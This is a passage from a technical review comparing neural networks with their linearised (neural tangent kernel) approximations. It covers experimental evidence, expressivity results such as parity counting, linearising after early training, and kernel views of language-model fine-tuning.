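In the top two rows, the networks' errors were about three times as large as their kernels'. The errors should have been similar if networks of this width behaved like their kernels. The second layer reduced the network's error by about 7% and hardly changed the kernel's.

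The comparison isn't quite a fair test of the equivalence. The linearised network's prediction includes its random initial function, which training cancels at the training points but not everywhere else. Kernel regression leaves this function out, so even an infinitely wide network would have a larger error unless one first removed its initial output. Training for 3,000 or 6,000 passes at a learning rate of 0.002 may also have failed to correct some of the errors that shrink most slowly. The experiment shows that kernel regression can approximate a wide network's predictions poorly, but it doesn't show how much of the difference comes from feature learning.

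### Agreement during training

The best evidence for Wentworth's assumption comes from experiments that compare a network with its linearised version during training. Lee and colleagues trained a fully connected network with five hidden layers of 2,048 units to tell horses from planes in 256 CIFAR-10 images. Its outputs and even its individual weights closely followed the linear predictions. Their most demanding test used a residual network with 1,024 channels in each layer and all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. The network's outputs on individual images, loss and accuracy again stayed close to the linearised version's.

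Lee and colleagues concluded that a surprising number of realistic networks might be operating in the linear regime. But Samarin and colleagues point out that the residual network seems to have stopped training at slightly under 80% training accuracy, and that a gap in test accuracy seems to open towards the end. A network that trains for longer has more time to move away from its linear approximation. For comparison, the ordinary version of Chizat's widened ResNet-18 reached 99.4% training accuracy.

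Samarin and colleagues ran the same kind of test with LeNet on MNIST, giving both versions the same initial weights and the same order of training examples. At standard width, the outputs diverged immediately. Making the network 3 or 5 times as wide reduced the gap but didn't keep the outputs close.

The learning rate may explain part of the disagreement between these papers. Lee and colleagues kept it small enough for training to approximate the continuous process in the theory, whereas Samarin and colleagues chose the rate that gave the original LeNet its best accuracy. Samarin and colleagues accept that a much smaller rate might bring the linearised and original networks closer together, but they think feature learning is the main reason for the difference. Wentworth's claim was about networks in practice, so the rates people actually use matter more for it.

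A linearised network and the original can reach the same training loss while fitting examples in a different order. *Lazy vs hasty* (2022) compares them at equal training loss. The original network had a lower loss on easy examples and a higher loss on difficult ones than the linearised network. In runs with noisy examples, the original network started memorising the noise later and reached a higher test accuracy.

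Wenger, Dangel and Kristiadi (2023), in *On the Disconnect Between Theory and Practice of Neural Networks*, checked how much a network's gradients change within the region where training should take place. They used a condition from a proof that natural gradient descent, a relative of Newton's method, converges quickly. Let λ_min be the smallest eigenvalue of K at initialisation. The condition is that

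3‖J_θ − J_θ₀‖ / √λ_min ≤ ½

for every θ within a distance of 3‖y − f₀‖/√λ_min from the start, where J_θ is the matrix of training gradients at θ. A perfectly linear model gives zero on the left.

In tests with random parameter changes of this size, a network with one hidden layer and only 16 training points still violated the condition at a width of 10 million. For a wide residual network on 400 CIFAR-10 images, the condition's left-hand side was many orders of magnitude above ½, and it rose further with more images.

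Failing this test doesn't prove that training leaves the linear regime, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary for fast convergence. Random parameter changes may also disturb the gradients more or less than training does. Still, the result means that this proof doesn't justify treating practical networks as nearly linear.

### Tasks that favour the linearised network

The original network isn't always the more accurate one. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues kept the CIFAR-10 images and changed only the labels, which let them vary how well a task suited the initial kernel. They measured this with the *alignment* between the kernel and the target function f, which gives the correct label as +1 or −1:

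alignment = average of f(x) · Θ(x, x′) · f(x′) over pairs of inputs

The alignment is high when inputs with high kernel similarity have the same label. For the earlier kernel table with rows (2, 3) and (3, 5), the alignment is (2 + 3 + 3 + 5)/4 = 3.25 if both points have the label +1. If one has +1 and the other −1, it is (2 − 3 − 3 + 5)/4 = 0.25. The linearised network learns the first labelling much more easily.

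In one set of tasks, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues used as labels the signs of the kernel's *eigenfunctions*, the patterns of outputs that the linearised network learns independently of each other. Both kinds of network were less accurate on eigenfunctions with smaller eigenvalues. The original networks also took more steps to fit these eigenfunctions, and their weights moved further. But the linearised networks were much more accurate on these tasks than the originals.

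In another set, each image was treated as a point in the space of pixel values, and its label depended on which side of a flat boundary it lay. The researchers used the initial kernel to predict which boundary directions would be easy to learn, and the convolutional networks did learn those directions more easily. This time, however, the original networks were far more accurate than the linearised ones, even though the directions came from the linear approximation.

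The initial kernel can predict which of two tasks will be harder for a network, but not how accurate the network will be on either. This helps explain why researchers have successfully used linear approximations to rank tasks, despite the large gaps in accuracy elsewhere. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues trace the gaps in both directions to changes in the kernel during training, which help the network fit its training labels quickly but make it generalise worse on some tasks.

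The eigenfunction tasks are artificial, but they show that a linearised network can outperform the original. On ordinary image labels, the evidence from convolutional networks consistently favours the original.

### How the gap changes with more data

A comparison at one dataset size can be misleading, because the model that is better with 1,000 examples may be worse with a million. As Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, note, earlier comparisons of this kind had given divided results. (Among those they cite is *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks*, by Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues, from 2020.) They measured how fast the error falls as the training set grows. In many cases the test error L follows a power law in the number of examples n:

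L(n) ≈ c · n^(−β)

The constant c sets the overall level of the error, and the exponent β sets how quickly more data reduces it. Halving the error takes 2^(1/β) times as much data.

Researchers trained a convolutional network to tell dogs from horses in realistic synthetic images similar to CIFAR-10, then did the same with the network's finite kernel at initialisation and its infinite-width kernel. The finite-kernel model is the linearised network without its initial function. The last column is calculated from the exponents.

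| Model | Exponent β | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 0.307 | about 10 times as much |
| Infinite-width kernel | 0.213 | about 26 times as much |
| Finite kernel at initialisation | 0.185 | about 42 times as much |

If all three models had an error of 20% with 1,000 examples and the power laws held up to a million, the error at a million would be about 2.4% for the network, 4.6% for the infinite-width kernel and 5.6% for the finite kernel. The kernels would be only 2 to 3 points less accurate than the network, so they could be said to capture most of its performance. But to match its error, the infinite-width kernel would need about 21 million examples and the finite kernel about 95 million. As the dataset grows, a difference in exponent widens the ratio between two models' errors, while a difference in the constant c alone leaves that ratio unchanged.

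Vyas and colleagues also checked whether their training settings explained why the network's exponent was higher than the infinite-width kernel's 0.213. It remained higher in every test. The network's exponent was 0.276 at a quarter of the original width and 0.279 at 16 times the original width. It was 0.333 with a learning rate three times higher and 0.262 with one ten times lower. It was 0.294 when every step used the whole dataset, and 0.310 without momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next. Without early stopping, the exponents were 0.292 for the network and 0.219 for the kernel.

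The experiments used a learning rate low enough for the linearised models to converge, so the catapult effect isn't needed to explain why the original network performed better. They also used the scaling in which the network and both kernels become identical at infinite width. The network's advantage must therefore come from its finite width and should disappear as the width grows.

They looked for this by fixing the training set at 4,000 images and widening the network. The finite kernel's error kept falling towards that of the infinite-width kernel, while the network's error fell at first and then began to rise towards the same value. In a second task, telling odd from even house numbers with 1,000 training images, they could use a width of 4,096, and the rise in the network's error was clearer. The gap therefore narrowed partly because the linear approximation improved and partly because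 the original network got worse. A wide network may do hardly better than its linearised version because it has lost the ability to learn features.

Vyas and colleagues claim only that networks have a better exponent than their kernels for some natural tasks and architectures, and the tasks they tested were image tasks with two classes. Their finding for the finite kernel agrees with earlier work that they cite, including that of Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues. They add that keeping higher-order terms of the Taylor expansion fixed at initialisation wasn't enough to match the network either.

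### When "almost as well" is true

All of these measurements come from image classifiers or small regression networks. None was made on a transformer trained from scratch, and only Liu and colleagues' study dates from 2025 or later. The conditions below therefore hold in image models but may not carry over to transformers, the architecture behind current language models.

Small training sets favour the kernel. *Harnessing the Power of Infinitely Wide Deep Nets on Small-data Tasks* (2019) compares a standard ResNet-34 with infinite-width convolutional kernels on random samples of CIFAR-10. These are the test accuracies in percent for the best kernel, which had 14 layers:

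| Training images | ResNet-34 | Infinite-width kernel |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14.59 | 15.33 |
| 320 | 33.15 | 36.57 |
| 640 | 41.66 | 42.63 |

With 10 images, the difference in accuracy between the kernel and the ResNet was smaller than the variation between samples. The kernel's lead was largest at 320 images, and with 1,280 the ResNet could already be more accurate. One would expect this if the ResNet's error falls faster than the kernel's as data is added. The result applies to infinite-width kernels, and a linearised ResNet-34 might have done worse.

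Vyas and colleagues point out that the equivalence between networks and kernels applies when the width is much larger than the number of training examples, so larger training sets require wider networks. Most overparameterised networks are much too narrow to meet this condition. Lee's residual network, for instance, had 1,024 channels but was trained on 50,000 images. Wenger and colleagues add that the required width also grows with depth, at least polynomially in the theoretical results they cite.

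A linearised network may need less width to match the original on an easy task. At 60 times its usual width, a linearised LeNet came within half a point of the original on MNIST, but the gap was 13 points on CIFAR-10. Samarin and colleagues think this is because complex images require more feature learning.

Stopping training early also improves the linear approximation, but sometimes leaves the network less accurate. Wenger and colleagues trained wide residual networks on successive image tasks and measured how much accuracy they lost on earlier tasks while learning later ones. In the kernel regime, wider networks should forget less, because their weights barely move. Wider networks did forget less when trained only briefly on each task, but mainly because they hadn't learned the tasks well in the first place. When the researchers trained the networks to high accuracy, extra width no longer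 reduced forgetting, and the weights moved a long way relative to their initial size, even in networks wider than those normally used.

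## What the linear approximation says about expressivity

A model's *expressivity* is the range of functions it can represent, whether or not training would find them. A full network can represent many functions outside its tangent space at initialisation. If its linearised version, which can represent only functions in that space, does equally well on a task, then the extra functions can't explain the full network's success.

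That inference needs Wentworth's premise, which often fails because linearised convolutional networks are usually much less accurate than the originals on ordinary image tasks. We still need to know how much we can learn from the inference when the two perform alike, and whether a gap between them shows that the extra functions are important. Both questions depend on what it means for a model to be able to produce a function.

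### Four senses of "can"

People use "expressivity" for at least four different things:

- *Representation*: does some setting of the parameters give the target function, or come as close to it as we like?
- *Memorisation*: on how many inputs can the model fit arbitrary labels?
- *Approximation cost*: how many parameters does the model need to get within a given error of the target?
- *Learning*: how close does a particular training method get with n examples?

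Learning isn't strictly a matter of expressivity, and Zhao treats expressive capacity, optimisation and generalisation as separate problems. Learning is on the list because test accuracy always measures it, and people often draw conclusions about the other three items from test accuracy.

The model f(x) = sin(ax), with a single parameter a, shows how much these senses can differ. It can memorise any yes-or-no labels on the inputs 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, however many inputs there are, because some value of a gives the outputs the matching signs. Yet it can represent only sine waves. Its linearisation around a₀ is sin(a₀x) + Δa · x cos(a₀x), which adds an adjustable multiple of one fixed function, so it can fit one arbitrary target value but generally not two. A linear model can fit at most as many arbitrary target values as it has parameters, a limit that need not hold for nonlinear models.

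### What the tangent space can do

With p parameters and one output, a linearised network can fit arbitrary target values on at most p inputs.

Montanari and Zhong (2020), in *The Interpolation Phase Transition in Neural Networks*, proved that a linearised network can get close to this limit. Their network has d inputs and one hidden layer of N units, and they linearise it in its Nd hidden weights. The inputs are random points on a sphere, and their number n grows no faster than a fixed power of d. If

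Nd / (log Nd)^C ≥ n

for a suitable constant C, then with probability close to one the linearised network can fit any n target values exactly. In simulations with 20 inputs, the change from failure to success came close to Nd = n. By that measure, about 200 hidden units are enough to memorise 4,000 examples.

The same analysis gives a lower bound on the eigenvalues of the kernel table. With ReLU units, and n between roughly d and d², the smallest eigenvalue is close to ¼, so there is no combination of errors that gradient descent corrects extremely slowly. The linearised VGG-11 did have very small eigenvalues, even on random pixels, so this result for two-layer networks doesn't carry over to deep convolutional ones.

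The full network doesn't strictly contain its tangent space. The two-parameter ReLU network, for example, can't produce the jump that appears in its own linearisation. But Montanari and Zhong point out that a network with twice as many hidden units can come as close as we like to any function in the tangent space. The trick is to subtract two nearly identical units. The function

[ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − ε)] / ε

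is 0 for negative x and 1 for x above ε, so it approaches a jump as ε shrinks. The output weights of 1/ε become enormous, and ordinary training is unlikely to find them. As far as representation goes, though, a two-layer network gives up nothing compared with its linearised version except a factor of two in width.

With enough width, the linearised network can also approximate almost any function. Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2019) note in *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension* that the tangent model of a two-layer network becomes a universal approximator as N grows while d stays fixed, meaning that it can get arbitrarily close to any continuous function on the sphere if the activation is suitable. A ReLU without biases is not suitable. Since ReLU(u) = u/2 + |u|/2, each unit is the sum of a linear function and an even one (one that gives the same value at x and −x). Its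 derivatives with respect to the hidden weights have the same form, so no width is enough to approximate a cubic such as x₁³ − 3x₁ on the sphere. Ghorbani and colleagues avoid the problem in their simulations by shifting the ReLU by 0.5.

Neither result says how much width a useful approximation takes. For that we need to count.

### Counting parities

Suppose each input has 100 bits, and each bit is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The *parity* of a set of bits is their product, which is +1 if an even number of them are −1, and −1 otherwise. There are 75,287,520 ways to choose 5 bits out of 100, and each gives a different parity function.

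These functions are mutually orthogonal. If we multiply two different ones, the bits they share cancel, because each bit squared is 1. This leaves a product of one or more independent bits, which averages to zero. The square of each parity function averages to 1, so together they behave like 75,287,520 perpendicular arrows of length 1.

Suppose we choose any p-dimensional space of functions without knowing which parity is the target. Let cᵢ be the fraction of the i-th parity's mean square that its best approximation in the space captures.

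1. Choose p perpendicular functions u₁, …, uₚ of length 1 that span the space. Then cᵢ is the sum of the squared correlations between the i-th parity and each uⱼ.
2. For a single uⱼ, the squared correlations with all the parities add up to at most 1, because the parities are perpendicular and uⱼ has length 1.
3. Adding over all p functions, the total of the cᵢ is at most p.

The average share is therefore at most p / 75,287,520, or about 1.3% for a network with a million parameters. Including the initial function adds at most one dimension. The share can be higher for a particular parity, since a space spanned by a million of the parities would capture those completely and the rest not at all. A fixed space needs about 68 million dimensions to capture 90% on average.

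A full network needs very little. Let s be the sum of the five chosen bits, which can be −5, −3, −1, 1, 3 or 5. The function

−1 + ReLU(s + 5) − 2 ReLU(s + 3) + 2 ReLU(s + 1) − 2 ReLU(s − 1) + 2 ReLU(s − 3)

alternates between −1 and +1 at these values and equals the parity exactly. This is a network with five hidden units and, counting biases, 511 parameters. By changing its weights, it can represent every one of the 75 million parities. Measured by approximation cost, then, the gap between the network and any fixed linear space is huge.

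None of this shows that training would find the right weights, and the same count suggests that finding them would be hard. At initialisation, the part of the gradient that depends on the labels consists of correlations between the parity and the network's parameter derivatives. By step 2, the average squared size of this part over all the parities is at most 1/75,287,520 of the derivatives' average squared size, so it is typically about 8,700 times smaller than the derivatives. Estimating a gradient from m examples leaves random noise of around 1/√m of the derivatives' size, so the label-dependent part would stand out only with something like 75 million examples. Networks can represent parities on uniformly random bits more efficiently than kernels can, but these parities are hard for both to learn.

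### One neuron, and polynomials

To show that networks *learn* something that kernels can't, one needs a target that gradient descent finds easily. Yehudai and Shamir (2019), in *On the Power and Limitations of Random Features for Understanding Neural Networks*, chose a single ReLU neuron,

y = ReLU(w* · x + b*)

with d independent, normally distributed inputs. They tried to approximate it by a weighted sum of r features drawn at random without knowledge of w*. The features can be almost any functions whose size isn't exponential in d, including the tangent features of a network with random weights. For some w* of length d³ and some b* no larger than 6d⁴ + 1, they proved that a mean squared error of 1/50 or less requires

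r · max|uᵢ| ≥ exp(c·d) / (200d⁴)

where the uᵢ are the weights in the sum and c is a constant. This holds with high probability unless r is itself exponentially large. Either the number of features or the size of their weights must therefore grow exponentially with the number of inputs.

Their proof resembles the parity count. Adding up about 6d² ReLU neurons that share one direction produces a zigzag wave along that direction. Waves in randomly chosen directions are almost uncorrelated with any fixed function, so a fixed set of features can't approximate most of them. Because each wave is a sum of neurons, the features can't efficiently approximate every neuron either.

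With 100 inputs, w* has length 1,000,000, so w* · x is typically around a million in size, and an error of 1/50 is a very strict requirement. Malach, Kamath and colleagues (2021) also point out in *Quantifying the Benefit of Using Differentiable Learning over Tangent Kernels* that the proofs that gradient descent learns a single neuron assume b* = 0, while Yehudai and Shamir's bound depends on a nonzero b*. Together, the two results therefore don't prove a separation, although Yehudai and Shamir doubt that the bias is a real obstacle to learning. According to the survey by Malach and colleagues, Ghorbani and colleagues close this gap by proving that the kernel error stays above zero even without a bias, if the width or the number of examples grows only polynomially with d.

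Ghorbani and colleagues also identify which functions the tangent model misses. They study two-layer networks whose inputs are spread uniformly over a sphere in d dimensions, where d is large. If the width N is between d^ℓ and d^(ℓ+1), but not too near either end, a network linearised in its hidden weights does no better than the best polynomial of degree ℓ + 1, even with unlimited data.

Counting parameters makes this plausible. With d = 100 and N = 1,000, the model has Nd = 100,000 parameters. That is more than the number of products of two inputs (5,050) but fewer than the number of products of three (171,700), allowing repeats. In simulations with 30 and 50 inputs, the tangent model did no better on a cubic target than always predicting zero. A full network with a number of units proportional to d can represent that target well. Ghorbani and colleagues showed this by using their knowledge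 of the target to align the hidden weights with the input axes, so they did not show that training would find such weights.

More width doesn't remove the limit if data are scarce. With infinite width, d input dimensions and n examples, where n is between d^ℓ and d^(ℓ+1), the kernel can learn only the part of the target that a polynomial of degree ℓ can express. This holds for every kernel that treats all directions in input space alike, including the infinite-width tangent kernel of a fully connected network of any depth. With 100 input dimensions and 100,000 examples, the kernel can learn at most the part that a quadratic can express.

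Montanari and Zhong extended this to finite networks with many more parameters than examples, where the linearised network can fit every training label. They found that it still predicts new points like a low-degree polynomial fitted with a penalty on large coefficients, even if one adds no penalty. For ReLU units and n well below d², its predictions match those of a linear model that minimises

(1/d) · (sum of squared errors) + ‖β‖²

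where β is the list of the linear model's coefficients. The rest of the fit corrects the training points and has hardly any effect elsewhere. In one experiment with 20 inputs, a degree-4 component made up 20% of the target's variance. The test error stayed well above zero even with about d² examples, because a linearised network needs far more data to learn that component. Successful memorisation therefore says little about learning.

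Moniri and Hassani describe a similar contrast when width, input dimension and number of examples all grow in proportion. If the hidden weights stay at their random values, the network can represent nonlinear functions but learns only the linear part of the target. With suitable learning rates, two gradient steps on the hidden weights can find relevant directions even in a target with no linear part, but only if the second step reuses the examples from the first.

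Photographs aren't spread evenly over a sphere, and the kernels that Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues studied in convolutional networks depend on direction. The exact polynomial degrees therefore don't apply to such networks, and a kernel whose directional biases suit the task can do much better than these theorems suggest.

### How much the kernel must know at the start

In most earlier separations, the kernel does much better than chance, and its error usually also goes to zero, but more slowly than the network's. So gradient descent may only be able to improve on something that the tangent kernel already gets partly right. Malach and colleagues proved a version of this claim, but also showed that it guarantees little.

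They measure success against always predicting zero. With labels of +1 and −1 and the loss ½(f − y)², that gives a loss of ½, and a model's *edge* is the amount by which it does better. They also assume that training sees the gradient only approximately, to within an error of τ, as it does when it estimates the gradient from examples. Let C bound the combined size of the network's output and its parameter gradient, for all weights and inputs. Suppose that the network's output is zero everywhere at initialisation, and that gradient descent reliably ends with a loss below ½ whatever the errors, as long as they stay within τ. Then some function in the tangent space at initialisation has an edge of at least

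τ² / (2C²)

The proof is short.

1. The true gradient of the loss at initialisation must be at least τ long. If it were shorter, an estimate of zero would be within the allowed error at every step, and training might never move.
2. The linearised network has exactly the same gradient at initialisation.
3. A step of length α against this gradient lowers the linearised network's loss by at least ατ − ½α²C². With α = τ/C², this is τ²/(2C²).

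With m examples, the error in the gradient is around C/√m, so the guaranteed edge over a loss of 0.5 is about 1/(2m), or 0.00005 for 10,000 examples. The theorem then guarantees only that the tangent space contains a function with a loss of 0.49995, even if the full network can reach a loss of zero.

Malach and colleagues built a task that shows the edge can be tiny. The labels are again parities, but a fraction α of the inputs comes from a biased source in which each bit is +1 three quarters of the time. In the biased inputs, each bit in a 5-bit parity has a correlation of 1/16 with the label, compared with 1/64 for any other bit. With 100 bits and the right learning rate, one gradient step from zero moves the weights of the relevant bits to about 0.04 and the other weights to about 0.01. The network contains a fixed module that multiplies all the bits whose weights have passed a threshold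 between these values, so its loss is zero after one step.

At initialisation, this network's tangent kernel is that of an ordinary linear model, whose edge is at most α/2. If α is 0.02, the linear model's loss is at least 0.49. Using a different fixed kernel hardly helps. Malach and colleagues combined the bias with the number of parities to prove that any fixed kernel with p features has an edge of at most α/2 + p/(2 × 75,287,520) on at least one of the parities. For the same α and a million features, this bound is about 0.017.

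Malach and colleagues acknowledge that the multiplying module makes this network very artificial. But they also trained an ordinary two-layer ReLU network with 128 hidden units on parities of 7 out of 128 bits. It learned the parity when some of the inputs were biased, while no kernel with as many features as the network's own kernel could have achieved a loss much below ½.

Their theorem also requires the initial output to be zero or very close to it. Networks with ordinary random weights often don't meet this condition without a correction for the initial output. In another task, a fraction of the inputs is a fixed pattern that is +1 on the relevant bits and −1 elsewhere, with random labels. This pattern reveals which bits are relevant, but no individual bit correlates with the label. If a network starts by predicting −1 everywhere, its first gradient step raises the output, and it raises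 the weights of the relevant bits most because those bits are more often +1. Gradient descent then reaches a loss arbitrarily close to zero if the fixed pattern is rare enough, while the tangent kernel at initialisation has no edge.

Here a kernel could succeed only if its design used knowledge of the inputs. Malach and colleagues prove that, for squared loss, one such kernel has a small edge over random guessing whenever the network learns the task. This kernel is the average of the tangent kernels at the weights that gradient descent would pass through if every label were zero. The proof guarantees only this small edge, and the tangent space at initialisation may still contain nothing close to the function that training finds.

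### Training only a few numbers

The theorems show that a network can need functions outside its initial tangent space, but several experiments suggest that it needs only a small part of the functions it can represent.

Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, restricted training to a random slice of parameter space. They set

θ = θ₀ + Pz

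where P is a fixed random matrix, and trained only the short list z. A fully connected network with 199,210 parameters needed about 750 trainable numbers to reach 90% of its usual accuracy on MNIST, and a small convolutional network needed about 290. This threshold is fairly low, since logistic regression on the raw pixels already passes it with 7,850 parameters. Memorising randomly labelled digits took far more dimensions, so the number depends on the task as well as the network.

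The experiment gives an upper limit on the number of parameters needed for the approximation, because training found solutions with that many. It doesn't show that a linear approximation would be enough. The network remains nonlinear in z, so varying its 750 parameters produces a curved family of functions, as varying a does in sin(ax). The parity bound doesn't apply to such a family. If we linearised the restricted network as well, it would have at most 750 fixed functions to combine.

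In *How Many Degrees of Freedom Do We Need to Train Deep Networks* (2021), Larsen, Fort and colleagues trained the full network once, found the main directions in which its weights had moved, and trained again from the same start in those directions only. These "lottery subspaces" needed far fewer dimensions than random ones. Like a winning ticket, a lottery subspace depends on a full training run that has already found a solution. It shows that a small family of functions contains a good one, but not that anyone could have identified that family before training.

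Frankle, Schwab and Morcos (2020), in *Training BatchNorm and Only BatchNorm*, froze all the ordinary weights of a residual network at their random values and trained only its batch-normalisation parameters, which rescale and shift the signal in each channel. A very deep network trained this way reached 82% accuracy on CIFAR-10, well above the 42 to 66% of the linearised convolutional networks, which could adjust every parameter, although the architectures were very different. Training the same number of randomly chosen weights elsewhere in the network worked much less well, so the number of trainable parameters isn't what matters most. The experiment is about learning, but it also shows what random features can represent when a network can rescale them and switch some of them off. The rescaled signals pass through further ReLUs, so again the model isn't linear in its trained parameters.

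### Whether the inference survives

When a linearised network matches the original, the inference is sound for that task, width and amount of data. For example, a LeNet widened 60 times is only half a percentage point more accurate on MNIST than its linearised version. But the gap may not stay this small on larger datasets, where the original's error may fall faster.

A linearised network can do worse than the full network even when it can represent a good function, so worse performance doesn't show that it lacks one. A wide enough tangent space contains close approximations to Montanari and Zhong's degree-4 target, and the training labels don't rule them out. Training still selects a poor approximation, because it favours low-degree functions until there is much more data. Being able to represent more functions doesn't always help either. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues found tasks on which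 the full network did worse than its linearised version.

Biased parities are the clearest case against using the linear approximation to dismiss expressivity altogether. The solution lies almost entirely outside the initial tangent space, and gradient descent reaches it in one step by identifying which bits matter. Yet a network with 511 parameters can represent the same solution. Only a small part of the full network's expressivity is useful, namely its ability to build a few features that suit the task.

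## Linearising later: after early training and around pretrained weights

A network has a parameter tangent space at every setting of its weights, not only at its random initialisation θ₀. So we can train it normally for t steps and then replace it with its linear approximation around the weights it has reached, θₜ.

The choice of t can determine whether the approximation can fit the data. For example, the earlier two-parameter network a · ReLU(x − b), linearised at its start, can't fit the third of the training points (1, 3), (2, 4) and (−1, 1). Ordinary training on the first two points moves b below −1. A linear approximation taken there can match any straight line at all three inputs, including x + 2, which fits the data exactly.

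Convolutional networks linearised at their random starting weights usually did much worse than the original networks on ordinary images. The example suggests that they might do better if linearised after some training.

### Switching to linear training partway

Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, tested this on ResNet-20 with CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 categories. Their procedure had two stages:

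1. Train the whole network normally, at a learning rate of 0.1, for a chosen number of passes through the data.
2. Fix the gradients of the outputs at their current values and train only the linearised network, for another 200 passes at a learning rate of 0.001.

They repeated this with different switching points and compared the results with 200 passes of ordinary training. Switching at the start gives the usual linearised network, with its random kernel, while switching later gives a kernel that the network has partly learned from the data.

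To track how far the kernel had moved, they compared its values on the training examples at two different times. If K and K′ are the two tables of values, the *kernel distance* is

1 − tr(K K′ᵀ) / (‖K‖ · ‖K′‖)

Here tr(K K′ᵀ) is the sum of the products of the two tables' matching entries, and ‖K‖ is the square root of the sum of K's squared entries. The distance is zero if the tables differ only by a constant factor.

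In the example with three training points, the kernel at the start has rows (2, 3, 0), (3, 5, 0) and (0, 0, 0). At a = 1 and b = −2, where the network fits all three points, the rows are (10, 13, 4), (13, 17, 5) and (4, 5, 2). The kernel distance between the two is only 0.06, although the first kernel can't fit the third point and the second can. A change in the kernel can therefore matter even when the kernel distance is small, so we also need to know how well a network trains with each kernel.

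In ResNet-20, the kernel changed quickly during the first few passes through the training data, then slowly and at a steady rate. The same happened with a constant learning rate, so the slowdown doesn't depend on the usual reductions in that rate. Accuracy also improved quickly during the early passes. When Fort and colleagues switched to linear training after three or four passes, the test error was at most a third of what it was when they switched at the start. When they switched after 30 to 90 passes (15% to 45% of ordinary training), the linearised network essentially matched the fully trained one. They found similar patterns in other convolutional networks, with and without batch normalisation.

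The kernel accounts for only part of the factor of three. The linearised network has better gradients, but it also starts from f(x, θₜ), the function that the network has already learned. The comparison also slightly favours linear training, because its error was reported at the stopping time that gave the lowest test error.

A linear approximation can match a network's accuracy without staying close to the network itself. Fort and colleagues tested this on a wide residual network by putting the weights from linear training back into the original network, and its accuracy didn't improve at all. Linear training had produced a better function, but at weights where the linear model no longer approximated the original network.

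The linearised network did worse when the switch came early, which could be because its gradients are fixed or because it trained at a much lower learning rate than the original. To separate these explanations, Fort and colleagues also continued ordinary training from each switching point at the low rate of 0.001 until it converged. For switches in the first few passes, this still beat linear training, so fixing the gradients hurts performance there even at a low learning rate. For later switches, the two methods did about equally well. The gap that remained until 30 to 90 passes therefore seems to come from the high learning rate, which kept improving the network in ways that neither kind of low-rate training could match.

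Keeping the second-order terms of the Taylor expansion reduced the error, but didn't remove the need for some ordinary training first.

### Is this why rewinding works?

Winning tickets in larger networks also appear only after a short period of ordinary training. For ResNet-20, Frankle and colleagues found a rewinding step of about 500, which is about 1.3 passes through CIFAR-10. The other times in this table come from Fort's experiments on both CIFAR datasets.

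| What happens in ResNet-20 | Passes through the data |
|---|---|
| Heavily pruned subnetworks begin to match the full network | about 1.3 |
| The error barrier between two copies falls close to zero | 2 to 3 |
| Linear training reaches a third of its original error or less | 3 to 4 |
| Linear training matches full ordinary training | 30 to 90 |

The first three times are close together. Fort and colleagues also found that the error barrier, the speed at which the kernel changed, and the advantage of ordinary training at a low learning rate over linear training all fell together over successive passes through the training data.

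Convexity gives a reason to expect some connection. With squared or cross-entropy loss, the loss of a linearised network is a convex function of its weights. The loss at any mixture of two solutions is then at most the same mixture of their losses, so there is no barrier between them. If training were linear from some point on, copies of the network made at that point would therefore end up linearly connected.

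Connected solutions don't imply linear training, and Frankle's results suggest that they can appear without it. Lowering the learning rate made pruned versions of ResNet-20 stable from initialisation. But in Fort's experiments, which used an even lower rate, ordinary training from an early starting point still beat linear training. The comparison isn't clean, because the training settings differed and Frankle's result is for pruned networks while Fort's is for full ones, but it suggests that low-rate training can be stable before it is linear.

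Fort and colleagues didn't train any pruned networks or manipulate the kernel to see whether the rewinding point moved with it, so the match in timing is only a correlation for now. A linear approximation at the rewinding point probably doesn't describe the tickets well. At 1.3 passes, linear training of the full network still falls well short of ordinary training, while a ticket rewound to about that point can match the full network, presumably by continuing to change its features.

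### Fine-tuning a language model as a kernel method

Most users of large models start from weights that someone else has trained. A language model first learns to predict text from a very large dataset (*pretraining*), and developers then train it further on a smaller, more specific one (*fine-tuning*). Linearising around the pretrained weights, now called θ₀, is an extreme case of linearising late. The gradients at θ₀ reflect what the model learned in pretraining.

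Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, asked when fine-tuning behaves like training with a fixed kernel. They required that the linear approximation predict how the outputs change and that the gradients stay nearly constant. They proved that fine-tuning a very wide pretrained transformer can meet both requirements under certain conditions, including one on the prompt.

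A good prompt turns a new task into one the model can nearly do already. To classify a film review, for example, one can add "It was" and a blank, then compare the probabilities the model gives to "great" and "terrible". The alternative is to attach a new output layer with random weights, which has to learn the two categories from scratch.

Chizat's condition for lazy training, that κ = E · C / G² is small, suggests why the prompt matters. If a prompt lowers the initial error E from 1 to 0.1 and leaves the curvature C and the gradient G unchanged, κ falls by a factor of ten. The model has less to correct, so it can reach the right answers before its gradients change much.

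In experiments on 14 language tasks, prompted fine-tuning often behaved like a kernel method, but not always, as Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues point out in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026). By the argument above, we should expect exceptions on tasks where no prompt brings the pretrained model close to the right answers.

### Keeping fine-tuning linear with a penalty

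Rahimi Afzal and colleagues therefore don't assume that fine-tuning is linear. They encourage it to be, by adding the same kind of penalty as Plenk and colleagues, (λ/2)‖θ − θ₀‖², which now pulls the weights towards their pretrained values. (The version for language models applies the penalty only when it wouldn't work against the reduction of the loss.) For squared loss and a constant penalty, Rahimi Afzal and colleagues prove that

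‖θₜ − θ₀‖ ≤ 2 · Lip(f) · ‖f₀ − y‖ · (1 − e^(−λt))/λ

where Lip(f) limits how fast the outputs can change with the weights and ‖f₀ − y‖ is the initial error. Without the penalty, the last factor becomes t, so the bound grows without limit. With λ = 5 it never exceeds 0.2. However, their bound on the gap between the *outputs* of the fine-tuned model and its linearised version keeps growing with training time even with the penalty, so it says little about long training runs.

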